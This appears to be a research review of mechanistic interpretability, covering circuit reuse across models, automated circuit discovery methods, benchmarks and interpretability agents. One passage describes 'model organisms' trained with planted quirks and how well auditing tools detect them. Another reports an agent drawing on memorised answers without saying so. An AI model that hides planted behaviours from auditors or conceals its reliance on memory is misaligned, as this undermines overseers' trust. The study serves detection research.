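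The researchers explained the formula as a consequence of superposition. Suppose the importance of a model's features falls off as 1/*r*^β, where *r* is a feature's rank and β is greater than 1. A model with limited room works best when its most important features each have their own neuron and the rest share. The number of features with their own neuron then grows as *N*^(1/β), where *N* is the number of neurons. With β = 2, for example, doubling that number takes four times as many neurons. Neurons that mix many features are hard to match across models, because each model mixes them differently.

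Any α between 0 and 1 corresponds to some value of β, so the fitted curve is only a weak test of this theory. A more demanding prediction is that matched neurons should come closer to having one meaning as models grow, while the others should not. In larger Pythia models, matched neurons concentrated more of their effect on a few output tokens, and unmatched ones did not. For vision, the team used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the images that most activated a neuron shared a single feature. Its answer was yes more often for matched neurons in larger models, and less often for unmatched ones. The researchers regarded both measures as proxies, since there is no agreed test of whether a neuron has one meaning.

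One example suggests that matching could help people choose which neuron to rely on. A matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages, and it scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An unmatched neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09, barely better than random selection at 0.06. A catalogue might have labelled both neurons "JavaScript", though the comparison covered only one neuron of each kind.

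### Circuits that keep their steps but change their heads

Another model may carry out the same steps as a known circuit, with or without using corresponding parts. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) distinguished these cases by tracing circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They studied four tasks, which were indirect object identification, greater-than comparison, gendered pronouns and subject-verb agreement.

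The types of head in the indirect object circuit appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. Individual heads then changed roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Late in training, head 5.9 stopped promoting the next item in a sequence (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), just as head 11.0 began promoting it more strongly. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady throughout.

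To find out whether the steps also changed, the team measured how much of each stage the expected heads accounted for. For the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, for example, they calculated

share = effect of ablating the S-inhibition heads ÷ effect of ablating all earlier heads

with both effects passing through the name movers. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly produce the answer. They stayed stable while individual heads came and went, and they were also high in the larger models.

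Researchers looking for this circuit in a new model therefore have good reason to expect the same steps, but not the same head numbers. The steps also varied a little, since Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads. Copy suppression heads lowered the right name's score in GPT-2 small, but those in Pythia and the negative mover in GPT-2 Medium lowered the wrong name's score. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits.

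A share of 50% means the model may also reach the answer in other ways. Tigges and colleagues also pointed out that they had tested only one family of models, all trained on the same data. They had used only tasks simple enough for small models, and they noted that such tasks can be solved in fewer ways.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces subject-verb agreement down to individual neurons in Pythia-1B and ten copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. All the models learned the task by about step 2,000 of 143,000, but the mechanism kept changing. In Pythia-1B, heads 15.7 and 15.2 at first carried the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, head 13.7 had become the most important. No model had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

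The neurons that process the subject changed less. In Pythia-1B, 42 neurons were needed to account for half the effect at step 8,000, but only 21 at step 18,000. All 21 were among the earlier 42, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end of training. Many neurons that had fed head 15.7 gradually switched to feeding head 13.7. The set of neurons generally shrank during training, but in two of the ten smaller models it grew again after sudden spikes in training loss.

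For the fully trained Pythia-1B, the researchers cut the circuit down to 18 neurons and attention head 13.7. Replacing their activations with averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Swapping in their activations from a sentence with a plural subject instead of a singular one, or the reverse, shifted the preference 83% of the way to the other verb. The figures were similar for Wikipedia sentences (73% and 82%), although the researchers had found the circuit using artificial ones. They chose some of the neurons by hand and knew that other heads and neurons carry part of the signal. The circuit also failed when they added an adverb to the sentences.

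### The same behaviour from different training

Both Pythia studies compared models with similar training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) varied the training method. They made 61 "model organisms", in the newer sense of models with planted behaviours, from two models of about a billion parameters each. Each organism was trained to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. The researchers used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the quirk appeared about equally often.

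The team then tested whether four interpretability tools could reveal the quirk. Their success varied widely between versions with the same quirk, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk. Quirks were usually among the hardest to find when they were mixed into a model's normal later training. They could be even harder to find when a model learned them from another model's answers. One tool, which describes activations in words, was right 16.3% of the time on models trained this way, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, although the team tested this with just one quirk.

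The study shows that models can behave alike but differ internally in ways that affect the tools. Similar behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a reference circuit found in one model will appear in another. The study does not show that the seven methods led to seven mechanisms, because it measured how easily tools could find a behaviour, not which neurons or heads produced it.

### Consistent parts and specific parts

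Li and Subramani say that within one model, a task's circuit should also be consistent, with the same parts appearing in different examples of the task, and specific, with different parts for different tasks. They tested both properties on two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. They used two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B.

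For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much every attention head and MLP block contributed to the answer, and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these. They measured consistency as

reuse = average over examples of (parts of the example's circuit that are also in the task's circuit ÷ all parts of the example's circuit)

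If an example's circuit has 20 parts and 18 are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 90%. The specificity gap is how much more a task's accuracy fell, on average, after removing its own circuit than after removing another task's.

They then repeated everything with individual neurons instead of heads and blocks. They ranked the parts using both EAP-IG, an averaging method, and RelP, the faster method that Arora and colleagues used for neuron circuits.

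| Parts and ranking method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Heads and blocks were consistent but hardly specific, while the reverse was true of neurons. The indirect-object task was an exception, since removing its neuron circuit did not change accuracy on the task. Autoencoder features, which Li and Subramani tested only in Gemma 2 2B, were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

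The low reuse of neurons may partly reflect the size of the circuits. These models have between 229,000 and 350,000 neurons, so the top 10% contains at least 22,900. Even the smallest circuits Li and Subramani tried, the top 1%, contained more than 2,000. If 18 neurons produced most of the behavior in every example, as in the agreement circuit, they would make up less than 1% of such a circuit, and reuse could still be close to zero. This explanation fits the finding that the few neurons that did recur mattered a great deal to their own task.

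The overlap among heads and blocks comes largely from the MLP blocks, which made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. Removing several whole blocks will damage almost anything a model does. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks. The other three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the beginning of the text, where there is little to copy.

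Li and Subramani also removed only the parts of one task's circuit that were not in another's. Doing so usually harmed the other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where removing the parts exclusive to its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

Circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits shared only 23% of their combined parts, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. If every circuit had 20 parts, that would mean seven or eight shared parts between the two methods and about 14 between the two tasks. So if two papers use different methods and find different circuits for the same task, that is little evidence that their models work differently.

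### Two readings of overlap

High overlap between tasks could mean that a model has general machinery, such as a way of looking up a word that appeared earlier, and uses it for many purposes. Li and Subramani considered this possibility and suggested that such reuse might help models generalise. Overlap could also mean that the method keeps picking out parts that every task needs, in which case the circuit reveals little about any one task. Disabling such a part would disrupt two tasks even if the model performs them in different ways.

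The Colored Objects comparison supports the first reading for several heads in GPT-2 Medium, because those heads do the same job in both tasks. Nobody has shown this for the shared MLP blocks, where the second reading has more support. In the neuron results, circuits for different tasks had almost no neurons in common, except for the two sets of science questions, so two tasks that rely on the same block probably rely on different neurons inside it.

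Whether the same attention heads matter across tasks seems to depend on their layer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, compared twelve tasks in GPT-2 small using a method that needs only paraphrases of each prompt, rather than pairs of prompts with contrasting answers. They found nine heads in the first three layers that mattered to all twelve tasks. Keeping only the directions in the residual stream that these heads use increased support for the right answer on every task. The paper links these early heads to induction, although GPT-2 small's known induction heads are in layers 5 and 6. But one of the nine, head 0.1, is a duplicate-token head in the indirect object circuit, and many tasks could rely on detecting repeated words.

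Heads that served one task, or a few related ones, were in layers 7 to 11. Six of the seven heads that the method identified as specific to indirect objects belong to the circuit of 26 heads that researchers had traced by hand. This is good evidence that parts of that circuit are not just general-purpose.

"Specific" here means specific among the twelve tasks tested, using thresholds that Zhang and colleagues chose. They described heads 9.1 and 10.7 as specialized for comparing numbers, but McDougall and colleagues had already found that head 10.7 suppresses repeated words in ordinary text. Keeping only the directions used by these two heads helped on both number tasks but lowered the score on indirect objects by 0.50, as expected if head 10.7 was suppressing the correct name. Suppressing repetition may also be how head 10.7 helps with numbers, since a model given "1732" needs to avoid repeating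 "32".

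## How far shared neurons and circuits speed up other research

Researchers often check new methods against the 26-head circuit, which has already been traced. They also use circuits to predict or change what a model does, and the tools built around well-known cases make it easier for newcomers to start. There is much more evidence that people reuse circuits and tools in these ways than that doing so saves time.

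### Automatic search, scored against circuits found by hand

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that researchers who traced circuits by hand mostly followed the same routine. They chose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decided which units to treat as parts, and then patched connections repeatedly to see which ones they could discard. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the last step. It treats the model as a set of heads and MLP blocks joined by edges, about 32,000 of them in GPT-2 small, and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the signal from an altered prompt and deletes the edge for good if

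(difference from the full model without the edge) − (difference with it) < τ

The difference is the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit.

The team checked the edges ACDC kept against circuits from earlier papers. The score was the area under a curve that plots correct edges against false alarms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. ACDC scored 0.87 on the indirect object (IOI) circuit, 0.85 on greater-than, and 0.98 on the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in Python documentation. In one greater-than run, ACDC kept only 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand.

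An ACDC run on IOI took eight minutes on one GPU and returned nine heads, all among the known 26. It missed the negative name movers, which appeared only at a threshold so low that ACDC also returned many heads outside the published circuit. The results also depended heavily on the measure used to judge edges. With the task's own score instead of the KL divergence, ACDC fell to 0.59 on IOI and 0.46 on greater-than.

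ACDC is slow because it has to run the model again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these tests with an estimate:

estimated effect = (signal on the altered prompt − signal on the original) × slope

The slope is how fast the task score changes as the signal changes. If an edge's signal rises from 2 to 5 and the slope is 0.1, the estimated effect is 0.3. Two ordinary runs give all the signals and one backward pass gives all the slopes, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of edges.

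This method, edge attribution patching (EAP), beat ACDC on two of the three hand-found circuits. Its estimates were poor, however, accounting for only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects on the docstring task. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, EAP can still recover circuits well because it only needs to rank the edges correctly.

EAP can also miss an edge if the slope is flat at the original prompt. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) dealt with this by averaging the slope over five points between the altered prompt and the original. Li and Subramani used this version, called EAP-IG, to compare circuits across tasks.

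Some methods find circuits much faster than ACDC. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about five hours to find a circuit for one IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, while EAP and EAP-IG took less than ten seconds. The method in *Information Flow Routes* (2024) took five seconds for an IOI search that took ACDC eight minutes. But all of these methods return a list of parts or connections, and someone still has to work out what each head does. If that takes weeks, cutting the search from five hours to ten seconds barely changes the total time.

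### When the answer key is wrong

A method can score lower for being correct if the hand-found circuit it is compared with contains mistakes. On the docstring task, ACDC left out two heads that the original researchers had listed, 0.2 and 0.4, and included head 1.0, which was not in their main circuit. Heads 0.2 and 0.4 turned out to be irrelevant on the test prompts, and the original researchers had themselves added head 1.0 when they tried to improve their circuit. Conmy and colleagues noticed the error and removed the two heads from the reference circuit. If a method made a similar correction to a larger circuit, the correction might be mistaken for an error.

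The keys also contain some guesswork, because papers about circuits often name the important heads without testing every connection between them. To score edges on IOI, the ACDC team connected each head in one class to each head in the classes it feeds and added connections to the MLP blocks, which gave 1,041 edges. They warned that keys like this probably include edges that do nothing and omit some that matter.

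Hanna and colleagues recommended testing a circuit's faithfulness instead of its overlap with a published one. In their experiments on GPT-2 small, the circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG both contained most of the heads and blocks in the reference circuits, but those found by EAP-IG were more faithful on many tasks. A circuit can contain nearly all the right heads and still be unfaithful because it lacks a connection between two of them.

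The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) mostly follows this advice. It measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them, and averaged the gap from perfect faithfulness. Random circuits had a gap of about 0.7. EAP-IG did best on average. On IOI, its gap was 0.03 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, but on difficult science questions its gap for Llama was 0.22. Patching every edge exactly gave a gap of 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen 2.5, perhaps because it was so slow that the team used fewer examples.

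The benchmark includes two of its four tasks, IOI and arithmetic, because researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because they had not. MIB also keeps a private test set, which for IOI uses names and objects absent from the public data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, found that combining several search methods and filtering out parts with unstable contributions both worked particularly well.

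MIB still uses the IOI circuit in its second track, which tests ways of locating a concept inside a model. For the IOI baselines, the team examined only the heads that Wang and colleagues had found by hand in GPT-2 small, so they did not have to search the whole model first. Starting from a known circuit probably saves time, although the team did not measure how much.

### Models built to contain a known circuit

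Researchers can also avoid a faulty answer key by building the circuit first. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so they know the correct circuit in advance. One such program reads a list of letters and calculates, at each position, what fraction so far are "x", so "a x b x" gives 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5.

Compiled models differ greatly from trained ones, though. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no features are in superposition. These differences can distort tests of interpretability methods. ACDC recovered two compiled circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but scored only 0.68 and 0.20 when it replaced them with activations from altered inputs, even though the second method usually works better on language models.

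*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contributed 86 more realistic models by training ordinary-looking transformers to follow known circuits. During training, the researchers swapped activations between two inputs in both the known circuit and the new model, and trained the model's answer to change in the same way as the circuit's. They also swapped activations in parts of the model that should play no role and penalised any effect on the answer. Without this penalty, a model could give all the right answers while parts outside the intended circuit helped compute them.

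In tests on 16 InterpBench models, ACDC did well, EAP-IG was a strong competitor and plain EAP did poorly. On the hand-found circuits, however, EAP had generally beaten ACDC. The results also differ on MIB's one model with a known circuit, where a version of plain EAP scored 0.78 and the version of EAP-IG that did best overall scored 0.71. InterpBench's answer keys are more trustworthy than hand-found circuits, but its models are small and each performs a single task, with too few features to show superposition. The method that does best on them may not do best on a natural language model, where nobody knows the full circuit.

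### A search procedure trained on known circuits

Most circuit search methods start from scratch for every behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train one agent that could carry experience from one search to the next. At each step, the agent cuts some edges or stops. Its reward rises as the circuit shrinks and drops sharply if faithfulness falls below a target.

Khadka trained the agent on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, four variants each of IOI, greater-than and docstring completion, and then applied it without further training to seven others, including acronyms and subject-verb agreement. For the six of these seven with published components, the agent's circuits contained all or nearly all of those components. This is encouraging, but the circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges in a model with only 158 nodes, so they would include many heads by chance.

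The agent was also no match for existing methods on both size and cost:

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges (model runs) | EAP-IG: edges | Trained agent: edges (model runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 211 (11,918) | 1,000 | 1,123 (2,528) |
| Greater-than | 84 (4,383) | 100 | 464 (2,529) |
| Docstring | 502 (19,940) | 2,000 | 725 (2,448) |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 (4,155) | 100 | 390 (2,422) |

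All these circuits have a faithfulness of at least 0.9, except the agent's docstring circuit, at 0.89. EAP-IG needs very few runs. The agent's pronoun circuit also required about 40,000 runs of training on that behaviour, which are not included in the table.

The agent's initial training took about 600,000 runs. Across the ten behaviours Khadka compared, the agent used roughly 5,800 fewer runs per search than ACDC, so it would take about 100 searches to offset that training. If the extra training for each new behaviour is also counted, the agent would never save runs overall, and Khadka does not claim that it reduces total computing. The experiment does show that training on known circuits can help with finding new ones. After the short extra training, the agent found smaller circuits for most of the new behaviours than an agent trained from scratch for more than twice as long.

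### Circuits as instruments

A circuit is more useful if it reveals something about a model that ordinary testing would miss. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same sums written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model solved 87.4% of the problems in digits, but 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

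For each model, the team used attribution patching to find the top 1% of MLP units for sums in digits, and did the same for each language. They measured overlap as

overlap = units in both circuits ÷ units in either circuit

The average overlap with the digit circuit was 0.145 for English, so the two circuits shared about a quarter of their units. It was 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, which ranks the three languages in the same order as their accuracies. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75.

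The digit circuit could also help predict whether a model will answer a particular problem correctly. Models almost always failed worded problems that barely engaged the circuit, but strong engagement did not guarantee success. The circuit therefore predicts failure more reliably than success, and using it this way doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, a simpler signal, the model's uncertainty about its next token, was at least as good. Uncertainty accounted for 11.9% of the variation in correctness in English and 20.4% in Spanish, compared with 11.0% and 5.3% for the circuit. The circuit still added some information, but someone who only wanted to flag likely mistakes would probably start with the uncertainty.

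Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, used circuits to edit facts in a model. After an ordinary edit, a model may name the new prime minister correctly but still give the old one's party. The team used EAP-IG to find the parts of the model involved in such two-step questions, then trained only those parts. GPT-2 Large then answered 50.4% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 35.0% for the best earlier method and 24.1% when the same kind of training covered the whole model. On the larger GPT-J, the lead over the best earlier method shrank to three percentage points.

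De Varda and colleagues had to locate the circuit again for each model, and Zhao and colleagues for each fact. Neither group could have used a published list of heads instead. Their studies are evidence that circuits are useful, and that methods first tested on known circuits are too, but not that a shared circuit saved researchers from searching for their own.

### Cheaper to start, but is it faster?

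Shared software should help with the most tedious part of the work. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) complain in *CircuitKIT* that papers tend to come with their own code, file format and choice of ablation. Their library puts 13 search methods behind one interface and can find and test a circuit in four lines of Python. It also helps users turn their own data into the matched pairs of prompts that most search methods need. They argue that the lack of such pairs has largely kept researchers to the same few tasks.

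Better code can also save computing time. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) introduced a library that ran ACDC much faster than the original code, though the comparison used a model with only half a million parameters.

People use shared resources such as Neuronpedia, whose graphs let a newcomer explore a circuit without writing code. Counts of labels or graphs measure how much people use a site, but not whether they finish their research sooner. OpenAI's figures for Microscope come closer to measuring that, but they cover only how long it takes to look something up, not how long it takes to make a discovery.

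No published study appears to have measured the speed-up directly, by comparing researchers who start from a known neuron or circuit with researchers who don't. Such a study would give both groups the same unexplained behaviour and record how long each took to find an explanation that passed the same tests. AI agents could make this much cheaper, because the same agent, if it didn't already know the answer, could attempt the task many times with and without the known neuron or circuit.

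### Agents that have read the papers

That condition is hard to meet. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that proposed hypotheses about each part of a circuit and ran experiments to test them. When they compared its explanations with six published analyses, the agent seemed to do fairly well. But when they asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit without running any experiments, it listed the S-inhibition and induction heads exactly, by layer and number. It made only a few mistakes elsewhere, such as adding two heads to the duplicate-token class.

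During the experiments, the agent never mentioned that it recognised the task, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terms. To see how much it relied on memory, the team mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until the mixture was more than 70% scrambled, then fell sharply. An agent working purely from memory would not have been affected, so this one must have used the results to some extent. With less scrambling, it may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been clear enough to read.

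The agent also found a doubtful label in the answer key. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Grading against the published label would have counted the agent's finding as an error.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the memory problem by using 84 circuits from InterpBench and leaving out IOI. Their agents assigned each of 163 components to one of five general roles. The best model got 79% right, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. Detailed descriptions were harder, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1.

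The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but only 52% of its code ran without an error, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models may well have fewer problems with code. Evaluating better models will still require unpublished or artificial circuits, and the need may grow because those models could remember more of the literature.

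### The pull of small models and tidy tasks

Good documentation attracts more work to a circuit, which makes it harder to heed the warning in *Open Problems* about relying on convenient networks. The tools show signs of this narrow focus. Seven of the 13 search methods in CircuitKIT have so far been through validation only on IOI in GPT-2 small. Khadka left out induction, one of the best-known behaviours in language models, because its circuit in GPT-2 small had too many edges for the agent to handle.

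GPT-2 small also can't do many of the things researchers would like to explain, so studying it can't show how a model does them. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, it correctly answered 6% of simple multiple-choice questions and 3% of easy science questions, while Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered more than 90% of both.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and argued for more practical aims. It preferred to start from a problem that matters for safety, try simple methods first and judge progress by results on a concrete task. On this view, researchers need a better reason for another detailed study of a familiar circuit than that it is easy to study.

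Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious goal the same month. The argument for basic study is that a fix that works on today's tests may fail in a new situation, and researchers are more likely to foresee the failure if they know why the fix works. Researchers also can't easily tell in advance which findings will be useful. For example, Syed and colleagues tested attribution patching on three well-defined tasks in small models in 2023, and three years later de Varda and colleagues applied the same approximation to models with up to 32 billion parameters.
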